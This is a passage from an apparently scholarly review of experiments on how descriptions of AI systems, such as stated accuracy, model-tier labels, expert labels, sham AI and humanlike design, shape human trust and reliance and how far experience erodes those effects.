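The pattern also can't come from workers discarding a stated accuracy that the record makes very unlikely. A model that is really 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right only about 6 times in 100,000, and a model that is really 60% accurate would get all 20 right only about 4 times in 100,000. Workers who heard 60% therefore had as good a reason to drop that figure after a perfect score as workers who heard 90% had after a score of 55%, yet the two groups still differed after the perfect score.

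In the third experiment, 1,042 workers were told that the model's accuracy was 50% or 90%, and the model was then right in 55%, 80% or 100% of the first 20 cases. For the remaining cases, everyone saw identical predictions. Observed accuracy strongly affected how often workers switched to the model's prediction, at both stated accuracies. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even when observed accuracy was 55%, a condition in which the second experiment had detected no such effect.

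Yin and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the wider gap between the stated figures, which was now 40 points instead of 30. But a gap one third larger would hardly turn an effect near zero into a clear one, unless the second experiment had also underestimated the effect by chance. The 50% figure may also matter in itself, because a model that is right half the time on yes-or-no questions is no better than a coin toss, and someone who reads that figure may dismiss the model completely.

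Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, ran a similar experiment with 1,224 workers. The stated accuracies were 60% and 90%, and the observed accuracies were 55% and 95%. This time the model gave a confidence score with each prediction, and workers rated how likely each prediction was to be right. These ratings separate what workers believed about the model from how often they followed it.

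The table gives Rechkemmer and Yin's effect sizes as Cohen's d, which is the difference in means between workers told the accuracy was 90% and workers told it was 60%, divided by the standard deviation among individuals.

| Measure | Before feedback, model 55% accurate | Before feedback, model 95% accurate | After feedback, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believed accuracy | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
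| Agreement | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Switching | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The effect on believed accuracy did not shrink, but it was small to begin with. Before feedback, in the groups whose model was 55% accurate, workers told it was 90% accurate gave an average rating 2.7 percentage points higher than those told 60%. The confidence scores may have limited the effect, since they gave workers another number to use when rating each prediction.

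The combined figure for switching averages two very different effects. The average effect and the reported interaction imply that d was about 0.4 after an observed accuracy of 95% and about zero after 55%. So when the model did well, the description kept all of its influence on switching. Self-reported trust followed a similar pattern, but the description affected believed accuracy about equally whether the model had done well or badly.

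Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may follow a prediction only when they think it likely enough to be right. If so, seeing a model perform poorly would push most people's confidence below that threshold, whatever accuracy they had been told. The two groups would then behave alike while still holding different beliefs about the model's accuracy, and the stated accuracy could affect reliance again if the model improved. This does not explain why self-reported trust, which involves no choice about whether to follow a prediction, showed the same pattern as switching.

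### A summary in place of experience

In all of these speed-dating experiments, workers were told the model's "observed" accuracy only as an overall percentage, and never learned which predictions had been right. The feedback screen was in effect another description from the same researchers, though it covered cases the workers had just seen. An S of 13 to 18 therefore compares one statement with another, and people who watched each success and failure might weigh the stated and observed accuracy differently.

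These experiments also reinforced the original description to an unusual degree. Yin and colleagues repeated the stated accuracy beside every prediction in both halves, and Rechkemmer and Yin displayed both the stated and the observed figure throughout the second half. Workers also had little time to forget the description, since the median participant in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment finished in about 17 minutes.

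Self-reported trust has a further weakness because workers rated their trust during both halves only at the end. They had to recall their trust from before the feedback, and the feedback may have changed that memory. This may partly explain why, in both studies, the effect on self-reported trust shrank more than the effects on behaviour.

Without feedback, people seem to judge a model by whether it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, gave 301 workers 20 speed-dating cases on which most people feel sure of their answer. The model was 70% accurate for every group, but it matched the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of the cases. All the workers then got the same advice on ten harder cases. Those whose model had agreed with them most switched to its answer more often than those whose model had agreed least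 (d = 0.49), and also thought it was more accurate.

Lu and Yin repeated the experiment with 466 other workers and told them, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right 50% or 80% of the time. The stated accuracy affected how much workers relied on the model, and their earlier agreement with it no longer had a detectable effect.

In a third experiment, with 402 workers, people's confidence in their own judgments also affected how much they relied on the model. Disagreeing with it on cases where they felt sure made them rely on it less, but only if they also felt sure on the cases where they agreed with it.

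Lu and Yin gave no accuracy figure at the start, so they did not measure how a description loses influence. But if the two clerks from the invoice example never heard from the auditor, each would probably judge the program by how well it matched their own opinion of the invoices. If their opinions were similar, they might come to agree about the program and both be wrong.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, came closer to ordinary experience by revealing the outcome after every case. Their 1,511 participants, in two experiments, also predicted the results of speed dates. Feedback made people move further towards the AI's predictions, more reliably than explanations of how the model worked, but it hardly improved their accuracy. When the AI's advice turned out worse than a participant's own first guess, participants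 who had followed it trusted the AI much less on later cases and often moved away from its advice. A single summary after 20 cases cannot produce these changes from case to case. Ahn and colleagues did not vary a stated accuracy, so they could not test whether feedback after every case weakens the effect of such a statement faster than a summary does.

### Language models

With language models, researchers have tested the effect of a track record more thoroughly than that of a stated accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that studies of persuasion by language models had not systematically varied either. They varied the track record, using OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025.

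Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the model, which argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, its assigned answers were always correct, correct half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer. Among the 123 students who learned the correct answer after each conversation, the model persuaded them in the fifth 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. Among the 128 who got no feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

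Those students were unsure of their answer to the fifth question, which made them easy to persuade. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment with 420 students, in which the fifth question was one the student had answered correctly and confidently. They also randomly assigned which students got feedback. Among students who talked with the model and got feedback, it persuaded 67% if it had always been right and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain.

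Four results were enough to move reliance by 46 points, which suggests that a stated accuracy could lose influence within a few conversations if users always learned the right answer. But the difference between four right and four wrong is far more extreme than the difference between 80% and 95%, and users would take longer to notice smaller differences. The 128 students who got no feedback could check a description only against their own knowledge. They judged that the always-wrong model made mistakes more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally readily.

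Jones and colleagues also found that reliance tended to start high and fall after errors, rather than build up with success. If that is typical, an unfavourable description of a language model could lower reliance more than a favourable one could raise it.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) studies indicators that show how factual a chatbot's answers are. In its questionnaire, people look at one conversation and rate their trust in the chatbot, then rate it again after learning whether its answer was correct. Feedback on one answer can show an immediate reaction, but not how quickly an indicator loses influence. To estimate S for a language model, researchers could use a design like that of Jones and colleagues, adding randomly assigned accuracy figures, more conversations and a less extreme performance record.

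## Experiments with labels of expertise, model tier and AI support

People seldom hear a chatbot's success rate before they first use it. They are more likely to hear that it is the newest model or an expert in some field. Users can't tell from such a label how many mistakes to expect, so no particular performance record refutes it. They have to decide whether the system lives up to the label, which is hard when they can't easily tell good results from mediocre ones.

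### Model tier

Morabito and colleagues tested such labels on 162 people in the United States. Each person worked with one of six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic. The newest dates from August 2025. Participants first saw a landing page that gave a model's name and release year and compared its reasoning, speed and creativity scores with those of two other models from the same company. For one third of participants, this was the model they would actually use. The oversold third saw the page for a better model, and the undersold third saw the page for a worse one.

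Participants then spent at least five minutes on each of three tasks with the chatbot: trying to reproduce a picture, writing a message to an employer about a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms. Before and after the tasks, they rated the chatbot's usefulness and ease of use from 1 to 5 and its intelligence from 1 to 7. These ratings come close to trust in the chatbot's competence, but they do not measure trust itself or reliance.

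Before use, the oversold group rated usefulness 4.21 on average and the undersold group 3.96 (d = 0.43). For intelligence, the averages were 5.46 and 4.79 (d = 0.66). After the three tasks, the oversold group had lowered its ratings and the undersold group had raised them. Morabito and colleagues conclude that the gap narrowed but did not fully close.

The evidence that the gaps narrowed is stronger than the evidence about how much of them remained. The paper gives each group's average rating before use, but for ratings after use it charts only the change, and it does not test whether the groups' final ratings differed. Such a test might have been inconclusive anyway, because with 54 people in each group the standard error of d is about 0.19. If exactly half of each gap had remained, the values of d would have been about 0.21 and 0.33, and neither would usually be significant in a study of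 this size.

The lasting gap that Morabito and colleagues report is less surprising than complete convergence would have been. They present it as a surprise because theories of expectation disconfirmation predict that experience should remove it, but participants completed only three tasks and sent about 20 messages each (3,171 in all). The speed-dating experiments imply a prior weight of roughly 15 cases. If the landing page carried that weight and each message with its reply counted as one case, an ordinary Bayesian learner would still keep 43% of the initial gap at the end. If each task counted as one case, the learner would keep 83%.

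The oversold group also used weaker models on average than the undersold group, because it is impossible to oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst.

| Model actually used | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest in its family | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| Middle | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Strongest in its family | 0 | 18 | 36 |

This imbalance could have made the description seem to fade faster than it did. Let b be the number of points that one step up in advertised tier adds to a rating before use, k the share of this effect that remains after use, and c the number of points that one step up in real tier adds after use. On average, the oversold group saw a page 4/3 of a tier higher than the undersold group did, and used a model 4/3 of a tier lower. If every step counts equally, the gap between them is

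4b/3 before use and 4(kb − c)/3 after use.

For intelligence ratings, b is 0.5. If half of the label's effect remained (k = 0.5) and a better model added only 0.1 points per tier, the gap would fall from 0.67 to 0.2, or 30% of its initial size rather than 50%.

The same data allow a fairer comparison. Each combination of advertised and real tier had 18 participants, so 54 people saw the page for the strongest model in a family and 54 saw the page for the weakest. A third of each group used a weak model, a third a middling one and a third a strong one. Comparing the two groups' final ratings would show how much of the description's effect remained. Morabito and colleagues did hold the real tier constant when they related changes in ratings to the mismatch between the page and the model. The more a page undersold the model, the more ratings rose. This is good evidence that ratings converged,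 but it does not show how far.

According to the published procedure, participants completed the first questionnaires before seeing the landing page, in which case the page could not have caused the initial gap. The paper most likely describes the steps in the wrong order. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in intelligence ratings in only about one experiment in a thousand, and the questions refer to "this chatbot", which would have made little sense to participants before they saw the page. If the order is correct, the groups differed by chance at the start, and their ratings would have moved closer together on a second measurement regardless of the page's content.

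#### What the ratings followed

The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the work. GPT-5 graded each submission. The grades rose with the model's real tier (p = 0.003) but did not differ detectably between the oversold, matched and undersold groups (p = 0.51). Participants did not see these grades or any other objective score, so the experiment tests repeated use without formal performance feedback.

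The grades also did not predict how people's ratings of the chatbot changed. The standardised coefficients were −0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence, where 1 would be a perfect link. The changes were associated with whether the chatbot had met expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and with how much more confident people had become in their ability to do the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36). Morabito and colleagues infer that users judge the experience rather than the output.

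That inference is stronger than the evidence. When people also graded a sample of the submissions, GPT-5's grades correlated with theirs at only about 0.3, and at 0.16 for the acronyms. The human graders agreed with one another no better than they did with GPT-5. Such a noisy measure of quality could easily hide a modest link with users' impressions. Performance may also have affected those impressions indirectly, since people with better grades gained slightly more confidence (a correlation of 0.21). Finally, saying that the chatbot fell short of expectations is almost the same as saying that one's opinion of it went down, so the link between those two answers reveals little about what caused the change.

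The framing groups differed most on the acronyms. On a scale where 1 means that the chatbot fell short of expectations and 3 that it exceeded them, the undersold group averaged 2.37 and the oversold group 2.06. On the message to the employer, the undersold group averaged 2.26 and the oversold group 2.30. Everyone did the acronyms last, so Morabito and colleagues cannot tell whether the effect of the description grew during the session or was stronger on an open-ended task. The undersold group also had the better models, and model tier affected grades more clearly on the acronyms than on the other tasks, so better output probably explains some of that group's higher average.

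### Expert and novice labels

Participants in earlier experiments with alarms and detection aids had far more evidence, because they worked through hundreds of cases and learned the right answer after each one. The systems labelled "expert" and "novice" performed identically.

*The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust* (Spain, 2009) describes one of the best-known experiments, by Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007). Participants screened 200 images of luggage for forbidden items with advice from an automated aid or a human adviser. Each was labelled an expert or a novice and was right 70% or 90% of the time. When the automated aid was right 70% of the time, participants at first complied more with the "expert", meaning that they more often agreed when it reported a forbidden item. The difference faded as they learned how accurate the aid was, and by the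 end they complied more with the "novice". They also judged the "expert" aid more reliable than the "novice" when both were right 90% of the time, but less reliable when both were right 70% of the time.

This reversal appeared only when performance was mediocre. In the speed-dating experiments, too, the description lost the most influence after poor performance. Spain's explanation is that people expect an expert machine to be nearly perfect, so they forgive a novice's errors more readily.

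Other accounts of the experiment make its finding about errors less certain. Madhavan's 2005 dissertation on similar luggage-screening experiments, *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, reports that dependence on "expert" automation dropped after errors, but it compares that automation with "expert" humans, not with "novice" automation. In a later paper, *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan summarises the 2007 experiment as showing that people with "novice" aids were probably more sensitive to easy errors than people with "expert" aids, because they expected too little from a new system. An easy error is one where the aid missed an item that the user spotted without difficulty.

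The two summaries may describe different kinds of error. Compliance is how people respond when the aid reports an item, and false alarms damage it most. Misses mainly affect whether people believe the aid when it says a bag is clear. Users might penalize an "expert" more for false alarms and a "novice" more for misses, but this is only a guess. The experiment cannot support a general rule that users penalize experts more.

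False alarms would have been easy to notice in the later luggage study, because only 20% of the bags contained a knife. If an aid is right 70% of the time, both for bags with knives and for bags without, then in every 100 bags it will correctly report a knife in 14 and wrongly report one in 24. Nearly two thirds of its alarms are false, whereas 90% of its all-clears are correct. Users of an "expert" aid with that record would soon be disappointed by its alarms but seldom by its all-clears, so a researcher who measured responses to only one of the two could easily misjudge how well the label's effect had survived.

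#### Labels that lasted

Expert labels do not always lead to a reversal. In Spain's experiment, the more favourable label kept its advantage throughout. Spain also describes a 2008 experiment by Mayer, who gave people high, standard or low expectations of an automated aid for managing a warehouse. Those with high expectations depended on it more at first, but the difference was gone by the end.

In Spain's experiment, students looked for enemy vehicles and soldiers in grainy simulated radar images. Forty were told that their aid was the "Super Contrast Detector", made by a top military research firm and already used by American forces. Another 40 were told that it was the "Contrast Detector", which came from a small technical college and had "relatively ineffective" algorithms. Each image appeared for one second. On most trials, the aid then displayed a message that a target could be present,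 with 25%, 50% or 75% confidence. Participants decided whether a target was present, rated their trust in the aid's message and learned whether they had been right. They did 192 trials in about an hour.

| Measure | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before use (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 3.64 | 1.18 |
| Trust after use (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 2.84 | 0.47 |
| Trust in each message (1 to 5) | 2.92 | 2.50 | 0.42 |
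| How often people reported a target when aided | 58% | 52% | 6 points |

The trust scores after use average two questionnaires, one from halfway through and one from the end. Both groups lost trust, but the "expert" group lost about twice as much, and 40% of the initial gap remained. Spain found the gap significant both before and after use, but did not test whether it shrank significantly. In a rough check using the published statistics, the gap shrank by 0.71 points, which is about 2.2 times the standard error even on the cautious assumption that people's scores before and after use were unrelated. The groups therefore probably did converge.

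People had seen 72 of the aid's messages by the first of these questionnaires and 144 by the second. For 40% of the gap to remain on average, the label would have to count as much as about 65 observed cases, several times the estimate from the speed-dating experiments. But the margin of error on the remaining gap is wide, and the label's weight could be anywhere from about 5 to 300 cases. The calculation also treats trust as if it were a belief about accuracy.

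Spain had expected trust in the "expert" to fall faster during the task, at a rate that depended on the aid's stated confidence, but found no such pattern. This may be because the aid gave its advice as confidence ratings. The luggage aid said that an item was present or absent, and feedback then showed whether it was right. An aid that reports a target with 25% confidence is never plainly wrong about a single image. Users would have to compare its ratings with the results over many images to learn whether they were accurate, and Spain suggests that they judged this aid less harshly for that reason.

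People with the "expert" aid wrongly reported a target on 51% of the trials without one, compared with 45% for people with the "novice" aid, and their overall scores were no better. As with the language models, the label changed how people regarded and used the system without improving the results.

Even a lukewarm description of an aid can have a lasting effect on trust. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, 40 students used an aid to screen 400 bags, with feedback after each one. Half had first read about the aid's development and functions, including a warning that it was new and its credibility was not yet established. The other half had read nothing about it. Madhavan measured trust after each block of 200 bags, and it was higher among those who had read the description (p = 0.008). When the aid was right 70% of the time, they also agreed with 74% of its all-clears, compared with 63% in the other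 group. This difference in agreement disappeared when the aid was right 90% of the time. Madhavan suggests that knowing how a system works gives people a sense of control. Trust wasn't measured before use, so it is unclear how much of the initial difference had already faded.

### Conversations that confirm the description

A luggage-screening aid gives the same result whether or not the screener trusts it. But a chatbot's replies depend on what the user writes, so a description of the chatbot that changes how people write can also change the replies they get.

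In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) told people that a conversational AI had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives, although everyone talked to the same system. People who believed that it cared found it more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. The researchers also observed a feedback loop in which the user's messages and the AI's replies reinforced the user's initial idea of the AI. The descriptions had stronger effects with a more sophisticated AI than with a simpler one.

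Here the replies themselves differ, which an outsider could see from the transcripts, whereas in biased interpretation two people read the same reply differently. Suppose a chatbot answers warmly 90% of the time when people write to it openly, but 60% of the time when they are guarded. Someone who expects it to care writes openly and sees warm replies 90% of the time, while someone who expects manipulation is guarded and sees them 60% of the time. Both learn correctly from the replies they get, but their estimates of its warmth will stay 30 points apart for as long as they keep writing in the same way.

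The descriptions in the model-tier experiment may have had a similar effect. In the acronym task, Morabito and colleagues found that oversold users sent more and shorter messages, mostly orders, such as telling the chatbot to try again. Undersold users wrote at greater length and more often built on the chatbot's suggestions. The acronyms that oversold users submitted were also about twice as close to the chatbot's wording. But the oversold group had weaker models, and users have good reason to ask for another try when a chatbot keeps producing dull acronyms, so the landing page may have had little to do with their behavior.

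Researchers studying whether framing effects persist can give two groups the same chatbot, but they can't give them the same experience and also let them talk to it freely. Experiments with alarms and classifiers don't have this problem. Researchers could let some people converse with the chatbot and show others a fixed set of recorded conversations, regardless of which description each person had read. If a framing effect lasted only among the people who conversed, the chatbot's replies would be sustaining it.

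### Sham AI

In experiments with sham AI, researchers tell people that an AI system is helping them when none is. The method comes from medicine, where patients who take a sugar pill may feel better because they expect to. It is an extreme test of whether framing effects persist, because the promised benefit does not exist and people's experience cannot confirm it.

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, had people solve word puzzles online. In the first experiment, with 369 participants, the researchers told one group that an AI would watch them through their webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. They told a second group that the AI would make the puzzles easier after mistakes and harder after correct answers, and a third that they would get no support. All three groups solved the same puzzles without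 any AI. Both descriptions of an AI made people expect to do better, and this expectation lasted through the task. The description had no detectable effect on the number of errors.

In the second experiment, 100 people worked both with and without the supposed webcam AI. They rated their performance higher with it, but the researchers again detected no difference in errors. Across the experiments, people with higher expectations solved more puzzles. People who are good at word puzzles have reason to expect a good score, so this correlation does not show that optimism helps.

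Surprisingly, the second group's expectations also rose and stayed higher. These participants knew the rule the AI was supposed to follow, so they could have noticed that a mistake did not lead to an easier puzzle. They may not have checked, or may have found it too hard to judge each puzzle's difficulty.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to lower expectations as well as raise them. They tested 66 people in a laboratory and analysed data from 64. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and chose which of two letters it had been. They did 200 trials with a supposed AI switched on and 200 with it switched off. They believed the AI was using electrodes on their fingers to adjust the pace to their stress. Some had read that the system was cutting-edge and had improved performance in the past. Others had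 read that it was unreliable and risky, and that it had worsened performance and raised stress.

The negative description did not change participants' expectations. Whichever description they had read, they expected to do better with the AI on, and after the task they still believed it had helped. The negative description also failed to change expectations in an online replication with 95 people. Because the descriptions produced no framing effect, the experiments could not test whether one would persist. The belief that AI helps did persist, and participants seem to have held it before the study.

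This is hard to reconcile with Spain's experiment, where calling an aid ineffective lowered trust in it by more than a point on a seven-point scale. But Spain measured how much people trusted the aid, while Kloft and colleagues asked how well people would do with the AI compared with without it. Someone can distrust a system and still expect to do better with it than without it. Kloft's participants may also have doubted that researchers would build an AI that made people worse at a task. A description can set expectations only if people believe it, and Spain's description of a "novice" aid, with its small college and limited database, was perhaps easier to believe.

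Participants also performed somewhat better on average when they thought the AI was on. Kloft and colleagues fitted a model in which a person gradually gathers evidence until they have enough to make a decision. Under this model, participants gathered evidence faster with the sham AI. If so, they were partly right to believe they had done better with it, although the AI had done nothing. As with the caring chatbot, the description would have helped produce the experience that confirmed it. The difference in performance was small, and Kosch and colleagues had found none, so the effect needs further testing.

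### How easily users could judge the results

To discover that a sham AI is useless, people need to know how well they did with it and how well they would have done without it. In the first puzzle experiment, each person worked under only one description, so they couldn't make this comparison. In the letter experiment, each person did both halves of the task, but after 50 practice trials with feedback, they saw only a cross, a letter and a mask that covered the letter.

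Even with complete feedback, an individual could have learned little about whether the AI helped. Suppose someone identifies 80% of the letters correctly. Over 200 trials with the AI and 200 without it, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 4 percentage points. That person would find it hard to tell an AI that raised accuracy by 5 points from one that added nothing. A belief in a small benefit can therefore survive a long session even if the user isn't stubborn.

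Pointing at targets on a screen gives people much clearer evidence, because they see at once whether they hit. Von Felten and colleagues (2026) used such a task with 28 people and a sham AI. Expectations rose, but workload, usability ratings and pointing performance did not change. This fits the idea that a description influences judgments less when people can check them for themselves. With so few participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

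People also know without any feedback whether they are enjoying themselves. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Michalco and colleagues, who showed players good, neutral or bad ratings of a video game before they played it. Good ratings led players to rate the game higher if it lived up to them, but to judge it more harshly if it was not enjoyable. The same kind of reversal occurred with the "expert" luggage aid.

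Spain's results suggest the same within a single experiment. Half of the radar images were fairly clear and half were badly distorted. Trust in the aid fell over time mainly with the clear images, where participants could more easily see its mistakes. With the distorted images, they had little information besides the aid's output, and those with the "expert" aid followed it more often than its record justified. When it reported 75% confidence, they reported a target 82% of the time.

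The chatbot tasks also varied in this respect. Participants could compare their picture with the target image, and all three groups found that the chatbot fell short of their expectations on that task, with only small differences between groups. They had no similar standard for judging whether an acronym was funny, and the groups' reactions differed most on that task. But the same image generator drew every picture, so the real models could differ less on the image task, which may also explain why the groups differed less there.

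Even clear evidence does not always remove a framing effect. In the speed-dating experiments, a low stated accuracy still reduced participants' reliance on the model after they saw it score perfectly.

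## Humanlike and learner descriptions when the system makes errors

A description can change how much an error lowers trust even when it has no effect on average trust. Suppose three clerks all expect the invoice program to be right 80% of the time. The first has heard that an auditor tested it on many invoices, so she holds that expectation firmly, with a prior weight S of 40. The second heard the same figure from a colleague who tried the program briefly, so she gives it an S of 5. The third also has an S of 5 but has heard that the program is still learning, so she counts each error as half an error. The table shows their estimates for a program that really is right 80% of the time.

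| Cases seen | Firm (S = 40) | Loose (S = 5) | Lenient (S = 5, errors count half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| One error | 78.0 | 66.7 | 72.7 |
| One error, then four successes | 80 | 80 | 84.2 |
| 100 cases, 20 of them errors | 80 | 80 | 88.4 |

After a single error, the firm clerk's estimate and the loose clerk's differ by 11 points, but after four successes they are level again. A researcher who measured trust only at the start and the end would conclude that their descriptions had made no difference. The lenient clerk's estimate stays above the others and is higher than the program's performance warrants.

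Responses to successes help to distinguish a firm expectation from leniency toward errors. If the first label had been right, the firm clerk's estimate would have risen only to 80.5%, and the other two clerks' estimates to 83.3%. Researchers studying error tolerance therefore need to measure trust or reliance just before and just after a mistake, and again once the system is doing well.

### Humanlike advisers whose advice gets worse

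*Almost human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) reports three experiments in which people received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human. The advice gradually became less reliable. Trust held up better (the researchers call this trust resilience) when the adviser was more humanlike, and greater uncertainty magnified the effect. When the agents tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, the differences between them largely disappeared.

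Uncertainty had a similar effect on expert labels, which mattered more when people could not easily judge the results themselves. The repair finding suggests that a humanlike appearance adds little once a system responds to its failures as a person might, for instance by apologising.

A study in which the advice only gets worse cannot show whether people are lenient or slow to learn. A lenient clerk and a clerk who is slow to learn would both lose trust slowly as the program failed. If the program then recovered, only the lenient clerk would regain trust quickly. Resilient trust also does not help users once the advice has become bad, because they keep following it for longer.

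Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, replicated the work with a vocabulary task. Their 60 participants guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, received an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. Everyone worked with four agents: a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The recommendations were right 100% of the time at first, then 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. Some participants had watched a video introducing the agents beforehand. Trust declined differently from agent to agent, but there was little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

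Their design could have hidden a modest effect. Four agents and four levels of reliability make 16 combinations, so each had only six words if the words were spread evenly. Someone who had watched one agent go from perfect to useless might also have expected the next to do the same, whatever it looked like. If each person's ratings correlated at about 0.5, a study of this size would usually detect a difference between two agents' declines only if the difference was at least about half a standard deviation.

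The replication still weakens the claim that humanlikeness generally protects trust. An effect that appears in one set of tasks but not in a similar set tested with 60 people is either fairly small or dependent on the task. The replication does not affect the finding about trust repair, because Hapsari and colleagues set out to test appearance and reliability, not repair.

*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) also found that an aid's appearance had no detectable effect on students' trust or on how accurately they judged when to use its advice. The 98 students identified ships through a simulated periscope with help from the aid, called SAM, which was right about only 48 of the 96 ships. Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot, and others saw it as a camera lens. Fifty online workers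 had ranked the robot's picture as the most competent and trustworthy-looking of ten.

Students did better when a rising tone marked SAM's less certain answers. A voice that rose and fell at random also seemed more humanlike to them than a monotone, but it did not improve their performance. Every version of SAM had a man's name and a human voice, so even the camera-lens version was somewhat humanlike, and the experiment does not show what would happen with a purely mechanical aid.

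Carter and colleagues predict that any extra trust from appearance will fade quickly as users learn what a system can do. They cite a study in which novices placed more trust in robots with humanlike head movements until they better understood the robots' capabilities. They also cite an analysis of 25 older studies in which a humanlike face explained about 2% of the variance in reported trust, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.29. Many experiments would fail to detect an average effect that small.

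Other summaries are more favourable. *Talking body* cites an analysis of 78 robot studies, with about 6,000 participants, that found a medium-sized effect on trust. It also cites an experiment in which a "smiling voice" kept trust high despite evidence that the speaker was not trustworthy. The experiment bears directly on error tolerance, whereas the higher average trust in the 78 studies could come entirely from first impressions. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, reports mixed results from experiments on humanlike design. In one, describing an adviser as human affected whether people accepted its advice, but this effect appeared only after the researchers controlled for how competent the adviser seemed.

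### When humanlikeness makes an error worse

People may also judge a humanlike system more harshly because they hold it responsible. INSEAD Knowledge's *could more human ai undermine trust* argues that an AI's failures feel like betrayal when it seems able to act on its own intentions, and that people's trust depends more on its designer when it seems to have little agency.

An experiment with robots gives this idea some support. According to IMPO's *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, conversational mistakes by an expressive robot caused more suspicion and lower trust than the same mistakes by an emotionless one. The expressive robot's mistakes also raised people's oxytocin levels, which were associated with suspicion rather than affection.

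Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* appears to cover the same experiment, which used a robot called Pepper. Errors made people less willing to accept Pepper's recommendations, whether it was expressive or motionless. Ayaz, quoted in the blog, suggests that people treat an expressive robot's error as a breach between people and a motionless robot's error as a technical fault. Brain activity measurements fitted this explanation, but they were exploratory, and activity in a brain region is weak evidence of what someone was thinking.

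These results need not contradict those of de Visser and colleagues, because the mistakes were different. People may more readily excuse a failure at a task, such as an adviser's answers getting worse, when the system is humanlike. A robot that says the wrong thing in conversation breaks a social rule, and people may apply such rules only to humanlike systems. Researchers could test this by having humanlike and non-humanlike robots make both kinds of error.

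In *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, Guo (2026) had participants build block structures with guidance from a teammate, either a humanlike robot or a person working for the researcher. The second round contained a deliberate mistake, and before the third the teammate apologised, explained the mistake and promised to do better. Participants trusted the robot less at first, but trust fell more sharply after the person's mistake. It then returned to its starting level for the robot but not for the person.

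Guo had expected the robot's mistake to reduce trust more than the person's, because people often expect machines to be nearly perfect. Trust in the person started higher, which may explain part of the result, since ordinary learning would produce a larger drop after an error when expectations are higher. Guo also recruited participants through friends, some of whom played the human teammate. Some participants may therefore have known the person who misled them, or known people in common, which could have raised their initial trust and made the mistake more surprising.

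### Systems that improve and systems described as learning

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) illustrate the opposite pattern with a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives late. Most drivers would forgive themselves for the bad decision, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that had made it. They call this tendency to reject algorithms "algorithm aversion". The people they surveyed also believed strongly that humans were much better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. If that belief explains why people lose confidence in machines that make errors, users should tolerate more errors from a machine that they think can learn.

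Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, tested this with 452 online workers who forecast calls to a call centre. After eight practice rounds, the workers made a ninth forecast that determined their bonus. They made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice. Someone who starts at 5,000 calls, sees advice of 6,000 and changes to 5,400 has given the advice a weight of 40%.

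Some workers read that the adviser was an industry expert and others that it was prediction software, but the advice was identical under both labels. In one third of the conditions, the adviser was absent from the practice rounds. In the rest, workers saw its estimate and then the true number in each practice round. One version of the adviser erred by about 5.5% on average, with no steady improvement. The other version's error fell steadily from 12% to 4.5%. The table shows the average weight workers gave the advice in the ninth round.

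| Adviser's record in practice | "Industry expert" | "Prediction software" | Software minus expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen | 58.0% | 74.6% | +16.6 points |
| Steady errors | 64.2% | 39.9% | −24.3 points |
| Visible improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% | +8.7 points |

The label's effect reversed after steady errors. Neither effect is conclusive alone (p was above 0.1 before people had used the adviser, and between 0.05 and 0.1 after steady errors), but Berger and colleagues tested the change between them, which was 41 points (standard error 18). When the adviser visibly improved, the effect moved back by 33 points (standard error 16). These estimates are imprecise because people varied widely. The standard deviation implied by the standard errors is nearly 80 points, partly because the researchers kept weights below 0% and above 100%. They also excluded 184 of the 636 people who finished, for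 failing an attention check, giving implausible forecasts or answering unusually fast or slowly.

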